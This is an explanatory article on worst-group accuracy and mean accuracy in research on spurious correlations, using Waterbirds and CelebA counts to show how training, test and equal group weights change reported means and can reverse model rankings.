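# Worst-Group Accuracy and Mean Accuracy: What Each Measures and How Group Weights Change the Mean

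## Groups, group accuracies and the two summary numbers

Worst-group accuracy and mean accuracy both summarise how well a classifier does on test data divided into groups. Worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Mean accuracy is the average of its accuracies on all the groups, weighted by each group's share of some population. Research on robustness (roughly, whether a model still works on data that differ from its training data) usually reports both numbers, because a model can score very differently on them.

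Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained an image classifier in the standard way to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using Waterbirds, a benchmark they built for the purpose. The classifier's mean accuracy on the test photographs was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Guessing at random between the two answers would get about 50%, so the classifier does little better than chance on at least one kind of photograph in the test set.

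Both numbers are valid, but they measure different things. To understand what each one measures, the reader needs to know what the groups are and where the weights in the average come from.

### Groups and their accuracies

A group is any subset of the data for which we compute accuracy separately. In most of this literature, a group is a combination of a label (the correct answer for the classifier to give) and an attribute (some other property of the input, such as the background of a photograph). The number of groups is then the number of labels times the number of attribute values. Waterbirds has two kinds of bird and two kinds of background, so it has four groups.

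Sagawa and colleagues grouped two existing datasets in the same way. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the attribute is gender. Blond men are the smallest of its four groups, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never", so there are six groups.

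Whoever defines the groups chooses the attribute based on a suspicion about what a model might rely on. Groups can also be defined by label alone or by attribute alone. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that grouping by label alone turns the problem into the older one of class imbalance, where some labels are much rarer than others. Grouping by an attribute alone, such as a demographic category, turns it into a form of fairness research that tries to do as well as possible for the worst-served category. The arithmetic is the same in all these cases.

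Write n_g for the number of test examples in group g. The group accuracy a_g is the fraction of those n_g examples that the classifier labels correctly. The first summary is then

worst-group accuracy = min_g a_g

and papers as recent as *HSFM* (2026) still define it by this formula. The sizes of the groups do not enter into it. A group with fifty test examples can set the number just as well as a group with five thousand.

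The second summary needs one more ingredient, a weight w_g for every group. The weights are never negative and they sum to one:

mean accuracy = Σ_g w_g a_g

This is not yet a definition. It becomes one when somebody names the weights. They usually come from group shares, where a group's share (or prevalence) is the fraction of a stated population or dataset that belongs to it. The trouble is that there is more than one dataset to take shares from:

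- The training-weighted mean weights each test group accuracy by the group's share of the training set.
- The test-weighted mean uses shares of the test set. If every test example belongs to one group and only one, this is the plain fraction of test examples that the classifier gets right. The weight is n_g/n, where n is the size of the whole test set, so w_g a_g is the number of correct answers in group g divided by n, and the sum is all the correct answers divided by n.
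- The equal-weight mean gives each of m groups the weight 1/m, however large or small the group is.

All three means are in use, and two of them have nearly the same name. The 97.3% for Waterbirds is a training-weighted mean, which Sagawa and colleagues call average accuracy. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) defines "average test accuracy" as the equal-weight mean. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, report the plain fraction correct and state that this departs from earlier custom. They had good reason to do so, because some of their experiments leave two of the four Waterbirds groups out of the training set, and weighting by training shares would give those groups no weight. A reader may therefore have to check a paper's appendix to learn which mean is in a column labeled "Avg".

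### How Waterbirds is built

The bird photographs come from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a dataset that includes each bird's species and pixel-level outline. Sagawa and colleagues labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph of a location from the Places dataset. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

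The pictures are artificial, which is useful because whoever pastes the birds onto the backgrounds decides how often each kind of bird appears on each background. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, and the remaining 5% of each kind are on the other background. In the test set, half of each kind are on their usual background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the counts, and Roder and Schweighofer give the same four training figures. The shares below follow from the counts.

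| Group | Training photographs | Share of training set | Test photographs | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 11.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 11.1% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 5,794 | 100% |

The four groups in the Waterbirds test set are not equal in size. Each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds, but landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in both sets. So even on Waterbirds, the test-weighted mean and the equal-weight mean are different quantities.

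The minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Together they make up 5% of the training set (240 photographs) and half of the test set.

Sagawa and colleagues gave the test set a different mix of groups from the training set because they judged that the rare groups would otherwise be too small for accurate estimates. With the training set's 95-to-5 split, the test set would have held about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642. They could change the mix only because they were making the pictures themselves; they could not make more pictures of blond men for CelebA in the same way. But the test set no longer resembles the population from which the training photographs came, so the plain fraction correct on it does not estimate how the classifier would do on more photographs of that kind. To recover that estimate, they weight the group accuracies by the groups' shares of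 the training set.

They also set aside a fifth of CUB's training photographs as a validation set, which researchers use to compare settings before using the test set. Its backgrounds are also evenly split, with 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each. They warn that a validation set in a typical application would not be balanced this way, because it would be a random part of the skewed training data.

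Other versions of the dataset exist. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists 3,486, 184, 56 and 1,069 training photographs, which add up to the same 4,795. The small difference in the training counts hardly matters. The difference in the validation set matters more, because in this version it has the same skew as the training data and contains just 13 waterbirds on land. Two results labeled Waterbirds can therefore come from quite different conditions for choosing a model.

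### What changes between training and test

The link between birds and backgrounds in the training photographs is a spurious correlation, a link between attribute and label that holds in the training data but may not hold when the model is used. A rule that predicted the label from the background alone would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training photographs, or 95%, but on only half of the test photographs. The correlation in Waterbirds was created deliberately, but spurious correlations also occur by accident. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) mention image networks meant to recognise pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in the chest X-rays of different hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

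Subpopulation shift describes the same problem in terms of the data. The groups' shares change between training and use, while each group stays the same. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) define it formally in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts. The training data are a mixture of fixed distributions, one for each group, and the test data mix the same distributions in different proportions. They distinguish this from domain generalisation, in which the test groups are absent from training, as when a model trained on scans from some hospitals has to read scans from a new one.

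On Waterbirds, breaking the correlation between bird and background amounts to changing the group shares. A waterbird pasted onto a forest is the same sort of picture in both sets, but such pictures go from 1.2% of the data to 11.1%. If the groups themselves stay the same, a classifier's group accuracies also stay the same from one mixture to another, apart from sampling error, and only the weights change. A reader can therefore work out the mean for any mixture of the four groups from the four group accuracies, but not from a single published mean.

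### Two ways to train

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the technical name for ordinary training. It looks for the model parameters that give the lowest average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a numerical penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction. Every example counts equally, so this average equals the sum of the groups' average losses, each multiplied by the group's share of the training set. On Waterbirds, landbirds on land have 73.0% of the weight and waterbirds on land have 1.2%. The classifier that scored 97.3% and 60.0% was trained with ERM.

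Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model to minimise the highest of the groups' average losses instead of the overall average loss. The aim is a model that does well on every mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can never exceed the highest of them. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws an example from a randomly chosen group, multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss on the example, and rescales all the weights so that they sum to one. It then adjusts the model by an amount proportional to the group's new weight. Groups with high loss therefore come to have the most influence on training. The method requires a group label for every training example, but not for examples the model is given after training. Hu and colleagues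 had already proposed group DRO in 2018 for changes in how common each label is, and Oren and colleagues in 2019 for changes in the source of the data.

ERM's objective roughly corresponds to the training-weighted mean, and group DRO's to worst-group accuracy. But both methods minimize losses on training examples, while the two summary numbers are accuracies on test examples, and a model can have very low training loss without having high test accuracy.

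### How reporting both became the custom

Sagawa and colleagues reported average and worst-group accuracy together for each of their three datasets, and later work adopted both the format and the data. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which introduced a training method that doesn't need group labels for the training examples, used their Waterbirds splits unchanged. Koh and colleagues made performance on the worst group the usual metric for subpopulation shift in their benchmark, which extended the idea beyond Waterbirds to satellite images and online comments.

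In 2023, Yang and colleagues wrote that existing work mainly reported worst-group accuracy as "the gold-standard". They had some reservations about this, and their comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets added several other measures to worst-group and average accuracy. Ye and colleagues also call worst-group accuracy the most common metric for robustness to spurious correlations. Papers from 2026 still report both numbers. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses worst-group accuracy as its primary metric and also reports average accuracy, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports "Worst Acc" and "Avg Acc" for each of four benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA.

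Not every paper reports both numbers. The main results table of *ExMap* compares about a dozen methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. For one of them, DivDis, it lists a worst-group accuracy but has a dash in place of the mean, because the DivDis paper had not reported one.

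## What the lowest group accuracy measures, and why it is reported

Calculating a classifier's mean accuracy on a future population requires knowing each group's share of that population, which is often unknown. Worst-group accuracy can be calculated without those shares. It is the lowest mean accuracy the classifier could have on any mixture of the groups, and this is the main argument for reporting it.

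### The lowest accuracy over all mixtures

The proof is short. Call the lowest group accuracy a_min. Every group accuracy a_g is at least a_min, and the weights w_g are never negative and sum to one, so

Σ_g w_g a_g ≥ Σ_g w_g a_min = a_min

The mean equals a_min when all the weight sits on the lowest group. Therefore

min_w Σ_g w_g a_g = min_g a_g

where the minimum on the left runs over every possible set of weights.

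Sagawa and colleagues make the same argument about losses, with a maximum in place of the minimum. The average loss is a linear function of the weights, so it reaches its highest value at a corner of the set of allowed weights, and each corner is a population with only one group. With four groups, the highest average loss over all mixtures is therefore the highest of the four group losses.

The standard Waterbirds classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, so its mean accuracy would be at least 60% on any mixture of the four kinds of photograph, apart from sampling error in the measured accuracies.

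That figure is pessimistic, since hardly anyone will use a bird classifier only on waterbirds on land. Knowing a limit on a group's future share can give a better guarantee. Suppose the group accuracies are 99% for landbirds on land, 95% for waterbirds on water, 80% for landbirds on water and 60% for waterbirds on land, and that waterbirds on land will never exceed a fifth of the photographs. The worst possible mixture is then one fifth waterbirds on land and four fifths landbirds on water, with a mean accuracy of 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 80% = 76%. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, include a similar limit in their general formula, which caps how far the shares may move from those in the training set. They remove the cap for their experiments because research on spurious correlations usually assumes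 no reliable knowledge of the future shares.

### Two ways the guarantee can fail

The proof is only arithmetic, but applying it to a real population requires assuming that every new example belongs to a measured group and that the mix of examples within each group stays the same.

The assumption about coverage fails when a group is missing. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) removed one of the four Waterbirds groups from the training and validation sets but not the test set, and repeated this for each group in turn. Models trained with group DRO on the remaining three groups had an average worst-group accuracy of 42.3% on the full test set, compared with 87.3% when all four groups were present in training. On CelebA, removing groups in the same way lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 91.0% to 67.8%. Much of the drop is presumably because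 the models were never trained on the missing group. The guarantee fails because a researcher with only the validation set could have measured accuracy on just three groups, and the lowest of those accuracies does not limit how low accuracy on the fourth group can be.

Jo and colleagues tested what happens when the members of a group differ between training and test. In their version of CelebA, the blond men in the training set never wear glasses and the blond men in the test set always do. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the ordinary dataset. The same label and attribute still defined the group, so a worst-group accuracy measured on blond men without glasses would not have revealed the drop. The training-weighted mean fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%, because blond men are less than 1% of the training set.

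### Shortcuts and fairness

People also report worst-group accuracy for reasons that have little to do with unknown mixtures.

One reason to report worst-group accuracy is to find out whether a model relies on a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label only through a spurious correlation. A rule that labels Waterbirds photographs by background alone has a training-weighted mean accuracy of 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it gets every bird on the unusual background wrong. Sagawa and colleagues defined groups by combining label and attribute because they expected a model that had learned the correlation to do badly on the groups where it does not hold.

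However, the lowest group accuracy isn't enough to tell whether a model relies on a shortcut without the other group accuracies. Suppose a model gets 60% on waterbirds on land. If it gets 95% on waterbirds on water, the gap suggests that it relies on the background. If it gets 62% there, waterbirds are probably just hard for it. The guarantee about mixtures holds in both cases.

The other reason to report the lowest group accuracy is fairness to the worst-served group of people. A hospital that knows the exact make-up of its patients doesn't need a guarantee about unknown mixtures of groups, but it may still want to know the lowest group accuracy.

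This goal is called minimax fairness. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) define a group's risk as the classifier's expected loss on that group. A classifier is Pareto-efficient if no other available classifier is at least as good for every group and strictly better for at least one. Among the efficient classifiers, they choose the one whose highest group risk is lowest. They call the efficiency condition "no unnecessary harm" because it rules out any classifier that does worse for one group without doing better for another.

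### Group accuracy as recall

When groups combine a label with an attribute, all the examples in a group have the same correct answer. The group accuracy is then the fraction of those examples that the classifier labels correctly, which is the recall of the label among inputs with one value of the attribute. If "waterbird" is the positive label, the accuracy on waterbirds on land is the true positive rate among photographs with land backgrounds, and the accuracy on landbirds on land is the true negative rate among the same photographs. Yang and colleagues therefore describe worst-group accuracy as the worst-case recall conditioned on the attribute.

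A recall does not depend on how common the label is, so it stays the same when the mixture of groups changes.

Groups defined by the attribute alone do not have this property, because each of them mixes labels. Let p be the share of waterbirds among all photographs with a land background. The accuracy on that whole group is

p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (true negative rate)

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 60% of waterbirds and 99% of landbirds on land backgrounds. In the Waterbirds training set, 56 of the 3,554 images with land backgrounds (1.6%) show waterbirds, so the classifier's accuracy on land backgrounds is 98.4%. In the test set, 642 of 2,897 (22.2%) do, and the accuracy drops to 90.4%, even though the classifier is as accurate on each kind of bird as before. The accuracy of a group defined by attribute alone therefore depends on the proportions of the labels in it,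 and a comparison of two such groups partly reflects how common each label is in them.

### Worst-group accuracy and precision

Recall is the fraction of waterbirds that a classifier identifies, and precision is the fraction of the photographs it labels as waterbirds that are waterbirds. Unlike recall, precision depends on how common the label is, so a high worst-group accuracy does not guarantee high precision.

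Yang and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy with worst-case precision, the lowest precision for any label without splitting by attribute, across the more than 10,000 models they trained. On the datasets they plotted, worst-group accuracy had a strong negative correlation with worst-case precision, but a positive correlation with accuracy when all groups were weighted equally. They concluded that worst-group accuracy should not be the only metric, especially in applications such as medical diagnosis.

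A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 chest X-rays from two hospitals, 100 of them from patients with a disease, and does equally well at both hospitals. Hospital and disease status define four groups, but there are only two distinct group accuracies, one for diseased patients and one for healthy patients. The classifier gives each X-ray a score and reports disease when the score is above a threshold. Only the threshold changes between the columns.

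| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, reported diseased | 60 | 90 |
| Diseased, reported healthy | 40 | 10 |
| Healthy, reported healthy | 891 | 810 |
| Healthy, reported diseased | 9 | 90 |
| Accuracy on the diseased | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the healthy | 99% | 90% |
| Precision of "diseased" | 87% | 50% |
| Precision of "healthy" | 96% | 99% |

Lowering the threshold raises worst-group accuracy from 60% to 90% but cuts worst-case precision from 87% to 50%. There are nine healthy patients for every diseased one. For every 100 diseased patients, one percentage point gained in accuracy on the diseased group is therefore one more patient found, while one point lost on the healthy group is nine more false alarms. A point counts the same in either group when computing worst-group accuracy, but precision depends on how many patients it represents.

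Yang and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental, which seems too strong. A classifier that found 90 of the 100 diseased patients and raised only 9 false alarms would have a worst-group accuracy of 90% and a worst-case precision of 91%, better on both measures than the classifier with the high threshold. Both measures also rose together in their own Waterbirds results. With attributes known in training and validation, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% and a worst-case precision of 60.7%. Group DRO had 78.6% and 70.9%, and LISA, a method that trains on blends of examples, had 88.7% and 79.5%. The two measures move in opposite directions when a method mainly makes the model more likely to predict the rare label, but they can rise together when the method separates the labels better.

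### One group decides the number

Worst-group accuracy depends only on the group with the lowest accuracy, so a model with group accuracies of 70%, 72%, 75% and 75% gets the same score as one with 70%, 95%, 96% and 99%, even though the second is clearly better.

The tie is correct for the guarantee, because the worst mixture is equally bad for both models, but it is a defect when choosing between them. The efficiency condition of Martinez and colleagues would exclude the weaker model whenever the stronger one was available. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) goes further for cases with several groups, where many models tie on the highest group error. It proposes minimising the highest group error, then choosing among the tied models by minimising the second-highest, then the third-highest, and so on. Reporting a mean beside the minimum gives some of the same protection with less work.

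### Who draws the groups

Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are defined. Splitting a group can never raise it, because the whole group's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of its parts, so at least one part does no better than the whole. For example, splitting CelebA's blond men by whether they wear glasses would give the same model, on the same photographs, a worst-group accuracy no higher than before and perhaps much lower. If every example were its own group, worst-group accuracy would be zero for any model that made at least one mistake. Worst-group accuracies computed with different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable.

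A wrong guess about the attribute can also hide a model's reliance on a different one. Yang and colleagues mention earlier research in which reducing a model's reliance on one spurious attribute increased its reliance on another. If the groups record only the first attribute, worst-group accuracy can improve even as the model relies more on the second.

Labelling groups by hand quickly becomes infeasible on large datasets, so *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tried finding them automatically with a method called SpRAy. The labels it assigned were often poor for minority groups. In the worst case, only 20% of the examples in a group had the right attribute label. Training methods that used these labels usually corrected the models less well than the same methods with true labels. Because minority groups usually have the lowest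 accuracy, errors in their labels are also particularly harmful to the measurement of worst-group accuracy.

The best reply to this objection is that the groups are a hypothesis about what might change or what a model might exploit, and the guarantee covers only those possibilities. Sagawa and colleagues presented this as an advantage over protecting against every distribution within some distance of the training data, which can produce overly pessimistic models trained for implausible populations. Readers can at least inspect a named set of groups and object if they think the wrong attribute was chosen.

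### Levelling down

Critics of fairness metrics often point out that one can equalize groups by making the better-off groups worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down and illustrates it with an imaginary system for predicting lung cancer risk that has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients.

The developers first reclassify as high-risk the Black patients whom the system labeled low-risk with the least confidence. This catches more future cancers but also causes more false alarms, and the developers continue until the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable. They can close the remaining gap in recall by changing some white patients from high-risk to low-risk, but then more cancers among white patients go unnoticed and no Black patient benefits.

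Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that common methods lead to this result without anyone intending it. A rule that two groups must have equal recall does not specify what the recall should be. Developers therefore pick the most accurate model that satisfies the rule, and the way to satisfy it with the least loss of accuracy is to change the predictions about which the model is least confident, in both groups. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, the code achieved parity through gains for the disadvantaged group and losses for the advantaged one. Someone who saw only the size of the gap would not have noticed the losses.

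Making a model worse for the better-off group can close a gap between groups. This is a strong objection to measuring fairness by gaps, but it mostly doesn't apply to worst-group accuracy. If two groups have accuracies of 60% and 95%, reducing the 95% to 60% closes the gap but leaves the lowest accuracy at 60%. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) states more generally that if a model equalises the error rates of all groups at some level, a model that minimises the highest group error has no group error rate above that level. Martinez and colleagues prove a matching result for risks. They add that if a policy demands exact equality, one can start from the minimax model and then worsen its results for the better-off groups, a decision they leave to policymakers.

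Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves recommend "minimum rate constraints", which require every group to reach an acceptable rate, such as a certain recall. Applied to accuracy, this is a requirement on worst-group accuracy, since every group reaches, say, 80% exactly when the lowest group does. Levelling down does not raise worst-group accuracy, but part of the objection still applies because it does not necessarily lower it either. The model with group accuracies of 60% and 95% still has the same score as the model with 60% in both groups.

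### Hard groups and wrong labels

A low group accuracy need not come from a shortcut. The examples may simply be difficult, or their labels may be wrong.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, try to separate difficulty caused by a spurious correlation from other difficulty. They train the same base model twice, once with ERM and once with each example weighted in inverse proportion to its group's size, which discourages the model from using the correlation. They compare the probability each version gives to the correct labels in the worst test group. Their statistic K is the logarithm of the ratio of the reweighted model's likelihood to the ERM model's. A high K means that discouraging use of the correlation greatly helps the worst group.

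K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI. Yet ERM's accuracy varied between groups almost as much on MultiNLI as on Waterbirds, with standard deviations of 10.8 and 12.7 percentage points. On NICO++, an image benchmark that combines 60 classes with six contexts such as grass and water, K was −0.47, and the average worst-group accuracy across training methods was only 37.8%. By this measure, a spurious correlation is not the main cause of the low scores on MultiNLI and NICO++. But K depends on what reweighting can achieve, and training with group labels can help even when K is low. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with short training runs, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 66.0% to 77.7%.

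Waterbirds mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. Jo and colleagues discovered this when they tried to make the dataset harder by training on waterfowl and testing on seabirds in the group of waterbirds on land, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy unexpectedly rose from 90.6% to 91.7%. After they corrected the labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 94.1% on the original dataset and lower on the harder version. Label errors had accounted for several points of the model's apparent weakness.

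The problem also affects training. If no model could avoid a high error rate on one group, a method that minimises the highest group loss will concentrate on that group and may neglect groups where improvement is possible. In simulations, *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) increased the unavoidable error of some groups and found that group DRO's solution moved towards those groups.

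One proposed alternative is regret, the difference between a model's loss on a group and the lowest loss achievable on that group. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) constructs a case with one noisy and one noise-free distribution, in which minimising the highest loss gives a worst-case regret of 0.21, while minimising regret directly gives 0.03. It also gives a case where the model with the smaller worst-case loss is arguably the better choice. A practical drawback of regret is that the lowest achievable loss has to be estimated for every group. People in a group with high unavoidable error also still get wrong answers, so accuracy remains the relevant measure for them.

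### What a difference between groups shows about fairness

If some groups are harder than others, a difference in accuracy is not by itself evidence that a model treats a group unfairly. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examine how the best possible predictor, one that knows the true probability of the outcome for every set of inputs, would perform on groups defined by attributes such as race or gender. They consider several ways in which the groups' data can differ, and the best predictor does not ensure equal performance in any of them.

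Suppose each patient's risk of a disease, given the available measurements, is either 5% or 95% in one group and either 40% or 60% in another. The most accurate rule predicts disease for the higher-risk patients in each group. It is right 95% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. The rule uses correct probabilities for everyone, but the second group has more borderline cases. More data or a larger model would not close the gap, though better measurements might.

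Accuracy can also differ between groups because the outcome is more common in some than in others. If patients with the disease look alike in every group, and so do patients without it, a model that does not use group membership has the same true positive and true negative rates in every group. Its accuracy can still differ between groups, for the reason given above for land backgrounds. Splitting the groups by label as well removes this difference, but not the one in the example of borderline cases.

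Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation to help interpret a difference in performance between a group and the whole population. The evaluator picks a variable that might explain the difference, such as the inputs, the label or the model's score, and reweights the population until that variable has the same distribution as in the group. If the model's performance on the reweighted population matches its performance on the group, the variable accounts for the difference. They tested this on US census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in the inputs explained more of the performance gaps in predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 than in predicting whether someone has public health insurance.

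A bad model can also pass a test that controls for the inputs. If the inputs relate to the outcome in the same way in every group, any model that does not use group membership will pass, even one that performs very poorly because its training data contained few people from the group in question. Equal accuracies are not conclusive either, because the data may misrepresent the population in a way that no comparison within the data can reveal. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using controlled evaluations together with the ordinary group-by-group figures, and choosing the control variables based on knowledge of how the data were generated.

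## How the choice of weights changes the reported mean

For a given classifier, worst-group accuracy depends only on the test set and how it is divided into groups, while mean accuracy also depends on the weight given to each group. On Waterbirds, the common choices of weights differ enough to change which of two models has the higher mean.

### What each mean estimates

The training-weighted mean estimates how often a classifier would be right on new data with the training set's mix of groups. Sagawa and colleagues call this in-distribution accuracy. Researchers usually measure it on a random part of the data set aside for testing. It is the natural choice when the training data come from the place where the model will be used and the mix of groups there is stable. On Waterbirds, it reflects an artificial mix of groups, because Sagawa and colleagues chose how often to put each type of bird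 on the unusual background.

The test-weighted mean estimates accuracy on data with the same group mix as the test set. It is the right quantity if the test set's creators chose its mix to resemble the intended use. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) treats the Waterbirds training set as the source data and the test set as the target population. But a test set can have its mix for other reasons, as the Waterbirds test set does.

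The equal-weight mean is the expected accuracy if one first picks a group at random and then picks an example from it. This sampling need not match any real population. Researchers usually choose this mean to stop large groups from dominating the result. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) calls it balanced accuracy and notes that it equals the fraction of test examples classified correctly when all the test groups are the same size.

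Unlike the plain fraction correct, the equal-weight mean depends on how finely a researcher divides the data. If the researcher splits landbirds on land into those in front of bamboo forest and those in front of broadleaf forest, there are five groups instead of four, and landbirds on land have two fifths of the weight instead of one quarter. The mean may change even though the model's predictions are the same.

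A fourth option is to estimate the group shares in the place where the model will be used. Someone who wants to put a camera beside a lake could sort a few hundred photographs from the site by hand and weight the group accuracies by the shares found there. This mean is more relevant to that site than the other three, but it gives little information about performance at other lakes. Estimating the shares also takes some labelling, and it isn't possible for a benchmark with no particular intended use.

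### How far apart two means can be

Let w_g and v_g be two sets of weights for the same groups. The two means of one model then differ by

Σ_g w_g a_g − Σ_g v_g a_g = Σ_g (w_g − v_g) a_g

The difference is zero if the two sets of weights are the same. It is also zero if the model has the same accuracy a on every group, because the right-hand side is then a × (1 − 1). Otherwise, it is zero only if gains from some groups happen to cancel losses from others.

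Both sets of weights sum to one, so any weight that one group gains must come from another. The mean falls when weight moves from groups with high accuracy to groups with low accuracy. If t is the total weight that moves, the two means can differ by at most

t × (highest group accuracy − lowest group accuracy)

Weighting group accuracies by the Waterbirds test shares instead of the training shares moves 45% of the total weight from birds on their usual background to birds on the unusual one. The two means can therefore differ by at most 1.8 points for a model whose group accuracies all lie within 4 points of each other, and by at most 18 points for a model whose group accuracies range from 60% to 100%.

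The same formula gives the effect of an error in the estimated group shares. Moving 5% of the total weight from a group with 99% accuracy to one with 65% lowers the mean by 0.05 × 34 = 1.7 points. Rough estimates of the shares are good enough when a model has similar accuracy on all groups, but a model with one weak group requires a fairly accurate estimate of that group's share.

### An example with the Waterbirds counts

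The two models below and the lake are invented, but the training and test shares come from the real dataset. The lake's photographs are 20% landbirds on land, 40% landbirds on water, 10% waterbirds on land and 30% waterbirds on water.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99% | 94% |
| Landbirds on water | 75% | 92% |
| Waterbirds on land | 65% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on water | 95% | 93% |
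| Training-weighted mean | 96.8% | 93.7% |
| Test-weighted mean | 85.4% | 92.7% |
| Equal-weight mean | 83.5% | 92.3% |
| Mean with the lake's shares | 84.8% | 92.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 65% | 90% |

Model A has a higher training-weighted mean than Model B by about 3 points, but Model B is ahead by about 7 points on the test-weighted mean and almost 9 on the equal-weight mean. A paper that reported only "average accuracy" could therefore recommend either model, depending on which weights it used.

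Model B's means are close together because its group accuracies are. Model A's mean drops by 11.4 points from the training shares to the test shares, and most of the drop comes from landbirds on water rather than from its worst group, waterbirds on land. Relative to the 99% accuracy on landbirds on land, the extra weight on landbirds on water lowers the mean by 8.4 points, and the extra weight on waterbirds on land lowers it by 3.4. Waterbirds on water raise it by 0.4, since they lose weight and their accuracy is also below 99%. Landbirds on water have the larger effect because they are three and a half times as common in the test set as waterbirds on land.

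Suppose landbirds and waterbirds keep their present proportions, and the same fraction of each kind is on the unusual background. Model A then has the higher mean if that fraction is below about 19%, and Model B does if it is above. The fraction is 5% in the training set and 50% in the test set. Someone choosing between the models therefore only needs to know whether the fraction will be above or below about 19% where the model is used, not its precise value.

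This kind of reversal can happen only if each model is more accurate than the other on at least one group. If one model is at least as accurate as the other on every group, its mean is at least as high whenever both means use the same weights.

### How much one group can move each mean

A change in one group's accuracy changes the mean by that amount times the group's weight. If accuracy on waterbirds on land fell by 100 points, from perfect to zero, the three standard means would fall by very different amounts:

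- the training-weighted mean by 1.2 points
- the test-weighted mean by 11.1 points
- the equal-weight mean by 25 points

A more ordinary fall of 10 points would lower the training-weighted mean by 0.12 points, which a table with one decimal place barely registers.

The weights also determine how much a single test photograph affects the mean. In the plain fraction correct, every photograph counts the same. In the training-weighted mean, the 2,255 test photographs of landbirds on land share 73.0% of the weight, and the 642 of waterbirds on land share 1.2%. One mistake on a landbird on land therefore lowers the training-weighted mean as much as about 18 mistakes on waterbirds on land. In the equal-weight mean, one mistake on a waterbird on land has the same effect as 3.5 mistakes on landbirds on land.

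### A reversal in published results

The same reversal occurs with real models. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports the mean accuracy of several training methods on CelebA under more than one set of group weights. When the groups are weighted by their training proportions, ERM has a mean of 95.3% and group DRO 92.6%. When they are weighted equally, ERM has a mean of 81.2% and group DRO 91.0%.

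ERM's two means differ by 14 points, while group DRO's differ by less than 2. By the formula above, the means can differ by 14 points only if the group accuracies are far apart. Blond men make up under 1% of the CelebA training set but get a quarter of the weight in an equal-weight mean, so poor accuracy on them lowers that mean far more than the other.

The paper also reports accuracies between the equal-weight mean and the worst-group accuracy. It starts from equal weights and shifts them, within a limit δ, towards the groups where the model does worst. At δ = 0.1, ERM's accuracy falls to 70.5% and group DRO's to 89.9%. At δ = 0.2, they fall to 66.0% and 89.5%. These values are useful to someone who has a rough idea of the future mixture of groups and wants protection against being moderately wrong about it.

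### Why the usual Waterbirds mean uses training shares

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set to measure the rare groups accurately, so the overall fraction of test images classified correctly did not reflect accuracy on the population the training set came from. In an appendix, they say to weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, and most later work on Waterbirds follows this rule.

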